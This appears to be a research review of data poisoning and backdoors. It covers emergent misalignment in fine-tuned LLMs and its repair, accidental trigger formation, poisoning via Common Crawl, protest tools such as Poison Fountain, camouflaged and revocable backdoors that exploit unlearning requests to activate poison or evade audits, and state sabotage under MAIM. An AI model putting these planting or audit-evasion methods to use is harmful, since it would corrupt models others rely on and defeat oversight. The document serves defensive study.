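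Models can fall at very different points on the line, so the uncertainty that Domingues and colleagues found remains. The line also describes one trait across topics, while their benchmark measures several kinds of misconduct. A developer can use the line after measuring the rate on the training topic, but an outside poisoner would first have to predict that rate.

### What reversal costs

Reversing emergent misalignment appears to take little data. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure coding examples and fine-tuned it on secure code. Misalignment on their test fell to 0.1% after about 120 examples according to their main text, or 200 according to a summary table, which is 2–3% of the number of insecure examples. Fine-tuning on a similar amount of correct health advice instead lowered misalignment to 0.5%.

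The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests, where some kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Good data from another subject therefore seems to correct the general misconduct better than it corrects the original fault.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how quickly such repairs work. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, and 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They could also misalign the repaired model again, which they had failed to do before. The evidence comes from one model, but it shows that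 a superficial difference between the good and bad data can make a repair look better than it is.

Dubiński and colleagues used far more good data, but some misalignment remained. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misalignment on the standard questions fell almost to zero. But when they asked the model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. A developer who tested only ordinary conversations would have missed this.

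### Behaviour that appears without the intended trigger

To measure false activation, researchers give a backdoored model inputs without the trigger and count how often the payload appears. They run a clean model on the same inputs, because some payloads can occur by chance. Random requests reveal a backdoor that activates on any input, but finding one that activates only on inputs similar to the trigger requires requests that resemble it, such as ones with a related topic or format.

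The command-line backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted passed this test, even when a neutral identifier replaced the trigger. The backdoors in *SilentCall* often failed it when most of the data was poisoned.

Dubiński and colleagues show how the make-up of a dataset can create a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model answered the standard questions normally, but it sometimes gave misaligned answers when the same questions mentioned the sea or fishing. For example, it did so in 8.7% of replies to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user bored on a road trip. Training on poisonous fish recipes had led the model to give other kinds of harmful advice in other conversations about the sea.

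The table shows this result with two others from the same paper.

| Model and training data | Cue in the test | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | Sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Educational purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |

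The second row affects how to interpret the high doses in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Diluting insecure code with ordinary chat almost eliminated misalignment on the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With the Python cue, some misalignment remained even at 5% insecure code. Clean data can therefore confine a harmful behaviour to a narrower set of inputs without removing it.

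The third row qualifies the result of one of the original controls, in which the training prompts asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. This had seemed to prevent emergent misalignment, but GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the test questions also mentioned a teaching purpose. With the same cue, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was only 0.3%.

In a later paper, on what they call weird generalization, Betley and colleagues used data with no harmful answers. They took 90 personal questions and answered each with a fact that fits Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. Every question contained an unusual formatting instruction. They mixed these examples with about 3,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned GPT-4.1. The model normally identified itself as ChatGPT. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time when the formatting instruction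 was present, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. A filter that judged each training answer separately would have had little reason to remove any.

This backdoor stayed narrow, as the researchers saw nothing unusual without the formatting instruction. But an attempt to prevent it created new triggers. Inoculation prompting aims to keep a model from adopting an unwanted behaviour in general by adding an instruction to the training examples that makes the behaviour seem acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues told the model during training to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most models then claimed to be Hitler nearly every time they were tested with this instruction, but rarely or never without it. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often had this effect. All these tests kept the original formatting instruction.

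The new triggers were also unpredictable. When prompted to be funny while roleplaying, some models claimed to be Hitler 90% of the time and others never did, although the models differed only in their random seed. A second, differently worded inoculation prompt produced a backdoor that responded only to close variants of that prompt.

### What makes a backdoor narrow or broad

The difference in scope probably depends partly on what separates the harmful examples from the clean ones. In the recipe data, only the fish dishes were poisonous, and there was no harmless text about the sea from which the model could learn where the harmful behaviour should stop. The formatting instruction in the Hitler data was much more specific and is rare in ordinary conversation. However, the two experiments also differ in their models and payloads.

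*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers a more general rule, based on four behaviours in two models. A behaviour spreads less when the model learns it in a context further from its default persona, the character it normally presents. Training that preserves the default behaviour also limits the spread. Distance from the default persona can rank contexts, but according to the paper it does not give a calibrated estimate of how far a behaviour will spread.

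Misalignment also depends on the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that told them to do so. When later given that prompt, GPT-4.1 produced 11.6% misaligned answers if it had been trained on answers it wrote itself, compared with 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. After training on its own answers, it also showed no misalignment under a harmless variant of the prompt. In two other models, misalignment increased as the training answers became less likely to have come from the original model. But Qwen3-32B did not benefit from training on its own answers in a related test.

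A poisoner can therefore make a narrow backdoor more likely, but none of this research provides a way to set its boundary in advance.

### Poison released on the open web

Someone who publishes poisoned text on the web cannot choose who will train on it. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two open datasets, FineWeb and DCLM, are drawn entirely from it, as are 97% of the documents available for a third, Dolma 3. An attack aimed at one company can therefore also affect universities, small companies and the users of their models.

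Graf and colleagues based their 0.13% estimate for text planted in web comments on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. They looked for comment sections, then simulated planting text, extracting it and filtering the pages. They did not post anything on real websites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The first is the share of pages with comments, the second is the chance that text extraction keeps the planted comment, and the third is the chance that the page passes the filters. At this rate, getting 250 documents into the dataset would mean trying about 190,000 random pages.

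The estimated 0.13% of Common Crawl is larger than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of the documents. That comparison assumes a campaign that reaches every suitable page. The estimate also relies on one set of filters, and it may be too high because some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page does not show. Advertisements are not a workable route because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers extract.

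Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the simulation, this rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. Poison that reaches the dataset can still weaken later in training. The preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded considerably during clean fine-tuning.

Some groups are probably more exposed to data poisoning than others. A language with little text online is easier to saturate with poisoned text, so developers and users of models in that language face greater risk. Projects that publish their data sources and filters also give attackers more useful information.

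### Public campaigns against AI training

Some people now openly release poisoned data as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes a movement that hopes to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading data. The article also warns of collateral damage.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of three of these tools. One, Poison Fountain, serves text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors. The other two are tarpits, which trap web crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. They found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one tarpit page in FineWeb.

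Filters did little to stop the faulty code. Two thirds of Poison Fountain's code samples had defects such as broken logic, yet 93.6% passed the filters of StarCoder2, an open project for training code models, compared with 95.0% of real code. These filters mainly check a document's form, so they rarely detect errors in its content. Only 16.4% of the tarpit text passed the filters for ordinary text, but a trivial formatting change raised this to 91.9%.

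These figures show that the poison can reach training data, but they don't show that it has harmed a model. The 564 documents outnumber the 250 that planted a gibberish backdoor in pretraining experiments, but those 250 all taught the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors have no common trigger, so clean text should dilute them. Among billions of web pages, 564 documents probably have no noticeable effect on general accuracy. If they did, the damage would affect anyone who relied on the model's code or factual answers, including people who share the protesters' aims.

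Nightshade, a tool for artists, makes small changes to images so that a generator trained on them learns the wrong picture for a word. Zhang and colleagues report that in experiments by Nightshade's creators, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. This would affect everyone who used that prompt, whether or not the model's developer had taken images without permission. Later studies found that such protections weaken when model developers adapt their training or simply upscale the images first.

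People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days, which shows interest in the tool but not whether it changed any commercial model. Zhang and colleagues followed the text and code tools only as far as the datasets, and Graf and colleagues tested small models they trained themselves. These measurements therefore don't support the claim that public poisoning has made ChatGPT or Gemini worse. To test that claim, a developer would have to compare models trained with and without the poisoned pages, which an outsider cannot do.

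A poisoned model can also pass traits to other models trained on text it writes, even after that text is filtered. Someone who removes a poisoned page from the web cannot recall the models or synthetic text that the page has already influenced.

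## Poisons built to be withdrawn or activated later

Poisoners can sometimes reverse their own attacks by asking developers to delete the data they contributed. Privacy laws give people the right to have their data deleted, and regulators have sometimes applied that right to models trained on the data. In experiments, researchers have used deletion requests to switch poison on, switch it off and raise the developer's costs.

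### Camouflaged poisoning

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which the attacker contributes a set of poison images and a set of camouflage images that cancels their effect. The developer trains on both, and the model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the camouflage images. When the developer retrains without them, the new model misclassifies one photograph that the attacker chose in advance. In the paper's example, a social media filter starts to accept an indecent picture of a politician just before an election.

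A simple two-class model shows how examples can cancel. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let f(x) be the model's score for input x, and let the loss be −y f(x). If the data contains the same input once with each label, the two losses add up to

−y f(x) + y f(x) = 0

whatever the weights are, so training proceeds as if neither example were there. Deleting one of them lets the other take effect. In deep networks the cancellation is only approximate, and the researchers used correctly labelled images with changes too faint to notice. The camouflage works like a developer's repair data, except that the poisoner supplies it and can take it back.

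Even a perfect unlearning method does not stop the attack, because the deletion request covers only the camouflage, while the developer needs a model trained without the poison set. Removing the camouflage perfectly gives the model that training without it would have produced, and that model is poisoned. The closer a method comes to full retraining, the more fully it carries out the attack. Di and colleagues therefore tested mainly against retraining from scratch.

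On CIFAR-10, with 0.6% poison and 0.6% camouflage, the camouflage hid working poison at least 70% of the time in four types of network and about 30% of the time in two others. On Imagenette and the similar Imagewoof dataset, the poison worked in 25–50% of trials, and the camouflage hid it in 50–100% of those. The full attack therefore succeeded in only about 20–38% of trials on these two datasets, even though the altered images made up about 13% of the training data.

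Di and colleagues argue that an attacker could test attempts privately and use only one that worked. With a 20% success rate, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 89% of the time. But each of their trials also used a different target photograph, so some failures may have occurred because the photograph was hard to attack. An attacker targeting a particular photograph cannot switch to an easier one. An attempt that works in private testing may also fail in the developer's own training run.

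The attacker also needs to compute gradients on a comparable trained model, which they can do if, for example, they have the training data. Knowing the network's architecture helps, but the attack also worked on other architectures. *ReVeil* (2025) describes a backdoor version that can be prepared without access to the developer's model.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, also restricted the attacker to deleting images they had submitted themselves. In CIFAR-10, about 500 images carried the backdoor and 1,500 served as camouflage, all with correct labels. The researchers then requested deletion of 250 camouflage images. With SISA, the sharded form of exact retraining, attack success rose from 8.9% to 89.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.6 points. On ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, attack success rose from 10.7% to 80.3%.

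The large jump under SISA is puzzling. Exact retraining should produce much the same model as training with the remaining 1,250 camouflage images from the start, yet when Zhao and colleagues trained an unsharded network with about 1,000, the backdoor worked only 22% of the time. The 250 deleted images may have been responsible for most of the backdoor's suppression, but the comparison doesn't establish this. A large jump is easier to explain with approximate methods that use gradient ascent, because they push the model away from the deleted images instead of leaving them out. One such method raised attack success from 12.7% to 87.9% and lowered clean accuracy by ten points.

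A developer could respond to a deletion request by deleting everything the requester contributed, which would remove the poison along with the camouflage. An attacker could get around this by submitting the two from separate accounts. Comparing the model before and after unlearning would expose the attack only if the tests included the target photograph or the trigger.

### Revocable backdoors

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, built a backdoor that works from the start and that a later deletion request is meant to erase, for instance just before an audit. They designed the trigger on a stand-in model, simulating the training and the later unlearning, so that the backdoor would be strong before the request and weak after it.

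They poisoned 5% of the training images, again with correct labels. The deletion request covered 250 images in CIFAR-10, a tenth of the poisoned images, and 100 in ImageNet-10. The table shows the results for two approximate unlearning methods, with a trigger designed for each.

| Dataset | Unlearning method | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
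|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | First-Order | 98.4% | 25.1% | 94.3% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | UnrollSGD | 97.3% | 0.1% | 94.2% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet-10 | First-Order | 79.3% | 13.7% | 85.9% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet-10 | UnrollSGD | 85.2% | 7.0% | 85.1% | 72.4% |

The special design explains only part of these drops. The success rate of COMBAT, an existing backdoor not designed to be removable, also fell on CIFAR-10, from 98.5% to 46.0% with First-Order and to 17.6% with UnrollSGD. The loss of up to 14 points of clean accuracy could make a developer suspicious.

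Revocation also seems to require inexact unlearning. A model retrained without 250 of the 2,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images would still learn from the other 2,250, or 4.5% of the data. In Song and colleagues' tests, poisoning 3% of the data gave a 90% success rate. Exact retraining would therefore probably leave the backdoor working, and any later model trained on the stored data could learn it again. To withdraw the poison reliably, the attacker would have to request deletion of nearly all of it.

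Even where the backdoor stopped working, it may have been suppressed rather than removed, because the unlearning changed only the last 15 layers and the researchers judged revocation by whether the attack still succeeded.

The attack was harder to remove when more images were poisoned or the trigger was stronger. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, First-Order unlearning cut attack success from 69.7% to 5.3%, compared with 98.4% to 25.1% at the full dose. With a trigger 50% stronger, attack success after unlearning was 44.4%.

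The attacker has to contribute images, submit deletion requests and build a reasonable stand-in for the developer's model, but doesn't need access to the model. The attack only works if the developer honours the requests and uses a suitable method to do so.

### Making deletion slow and costly

A poisoner can also leave the model's behaviour alone and instead make the poisoned data take more computation to remove. Certified removal replaces retraining with a quick correction, but the developer must retrain from scratch once the total error from these corrections exceeds a limit. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) designed training examples that make the error exceed this limit quickly when the developer deletes them.

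The attack was tested on logistic regression. When the model was trained to tell handwritten threes from eights, the developer could normally process 132 deletions between retrainings, but only about 8 when the deleted examples were poisoned. If retraining takes 1,000 times as much computation as a quick correction, the average deletion then takes as much as about 110 quick corrections instead of 8.5. On three other datasets, the number of deletions between retrainings fell by 67–79%, and in some settings every poisoned request triggered retraining.

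Accuracy stayed almost unchanged, so ordinary tests would not reveal the attack. The attacker didn't need the real training data, because similar data worked about as well.

Making the model less sensitive to single examples raised the number of poisoned deletions between retrainings from 8 to 512, but lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 92.0%. Filtering out influential examples would discard some useful clean ones. An unlearning method with a fixed running time cannot be slowed down in this way, though Marchant and colleagues warn that the attack might then leave the data incompletely erased. The attack has no direct equivalent for large neural networks, which lack certified removal of this kind.

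### Who wants to use poisoning as an instrument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states hold back from seeking AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper lists poisoned data among the covert methods of sabotage, well below missile strikes on its ladder of escalation, and predicts that some of these methods would cause "minimal diplomatic fallout".

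Law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen argued in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024) that "carefully crafted precision tools" might slow China's AI development without breaking international law, though they did not advocate using them. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, advocates covert poisoning in Articles of War's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) and describes the goal as "controlled degradation" of an adversary's military decisions.

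None of these proposals depends on withdrawing the poison. Making the full case that data poisoning can be a measured and retractable tool would require showing that the poisoner can control the size of the effect, limit it to the intended target and withdraw it.

### Can the poisoner size the effect?

Poisoning can produce intermediate effects in simple models, but in deep networks extra poison mostly raises the odds that a backdoor works. Conti accepts that corrupted data would make misidentification more likely but would not guarantee it. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the unpredictability of training runs as useful cover for sabotage, but that unpredictability also prevents the saboteur from knowing how much damage a given dose of poison will do.

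The best counterargument is that sabotage doesn't have to be precise. A state that wants to delay a rival can use far more poison than necessary, or recruit an insider who can watch the results and adjust the amount. Conti considers an insider the most effective option, though also the riskiest. These options make sabotage more plausible, but an overdose doesn't control the size of the effect, because it sets a minimum and no maximum. An insider could measure the effect, but might also be able to tamper with the weights directly, which would make poisoning unnecessary.

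### Does the effect stay on target?

Conti proposes triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), the legal scholar Samuel White disputes that poison can be confined this way, because civilian and military systems share and reuse data. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, makes a similar point about models, which different agencies adapt and build into their own systems.

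Accidental spread is less of a worry if an insider poisons a closed military dataset with a well-made backdoor, which rarely acts without its trigger. But the poison can harm civilians even if it affects only the intended system, because a weapon that no longer recognises one army's vehicles may still fire at something else. Conti acknowledges that misidentification could lead to physical destruction, and that an adversary might blame the United States for civilian deaths.

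The law does not settle who would be responsible for such harm. White argues that the law of armed conflict can govern poisoned systems once fighting has begun, but that the poisoning usually happens earlier, when that law does not yet apply. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, states also disagree on whether digital data counts as an "object" under the law, which affects what protection it receives. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack* proposes holding whoever creates a countermeasure against AI, including poisoning, legally responsible for foreseeable harm.

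### Can the poisoner withdraw it?

Revocable backdoors are the best evidence that a poisoner can reverse an effect, but they rely on the victim's cooperation. A military developer is unlikely to accept deletion requests from a rival state. A poisoner who submits the requests through an intermediary has to identify some of the poisoned records to the developer. Copies of the model made before the deletion will also still contain the backdoor.

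With camouflaged poisoning, a deletion request that activates poison can look exactly like one that removes it. If a rival offered to remove the poison from a model by having certain records deleted, the developer could not safely accept without checking how a model trained on the remaining data would behave.

The poisoner could instead disclose the full poison set and let the victim retrain, which is a better form of withdrawal because it doesn't depend on an inexact unlearning method. But the victim has to pay for the retraining and trust that the list is complete, and disclosure doesn't undo decisions the model has already influenced. The poisoner could also leave a backdoor in place and never use the trigger. That avoids deliberate harm, but someone else might discover the trigger, or it might appear in an input by chance.

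White suggests judging peacetime data poisoning by the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that invokes basic humanitarian principles in cases that treaties don't cover. His considerations include whether harm is foreseeable, whether civilians depend on the system, and whether the effect can be controlled and reversed. He thinks the last consideration favors restraint because poisoning is often impossible to remove fully.

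### Deterrence and protest

Even a poison that met all three conditions would be hard to use as a deterrent. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and a developer who learns of a specific poison can start looking for it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a system of mutual sabotage threats would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and could also sabotage them.

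A state could advertise its general ability to poison models without revealing any particular poison. But Hershkovitz notes that a failure caused by hidden poison can look like ordinary error. This protects a saboteur who wants to remain anonymous, but the victim may then not recognise a limited strike as a warning.

Supporters can still argue that covert sabotage is preferable to the alternatives. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. That is a strong reason to want a milder option, but poisoning would be one only if its effects were limited in practice.

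Protesters need less precision, since they may simply want to make unauthorised data collection riskier. Bick (2024), in a legal newsletter, presents a related technique, altering an AI algorithm so that it makes specific errors, as legal self-help for protecting AI data and programs. Protesters who release poison on the open web cannot control whom it affects. They could later publish a list of the altered files so that developers can exclude them from new models, but this would not change existing models.
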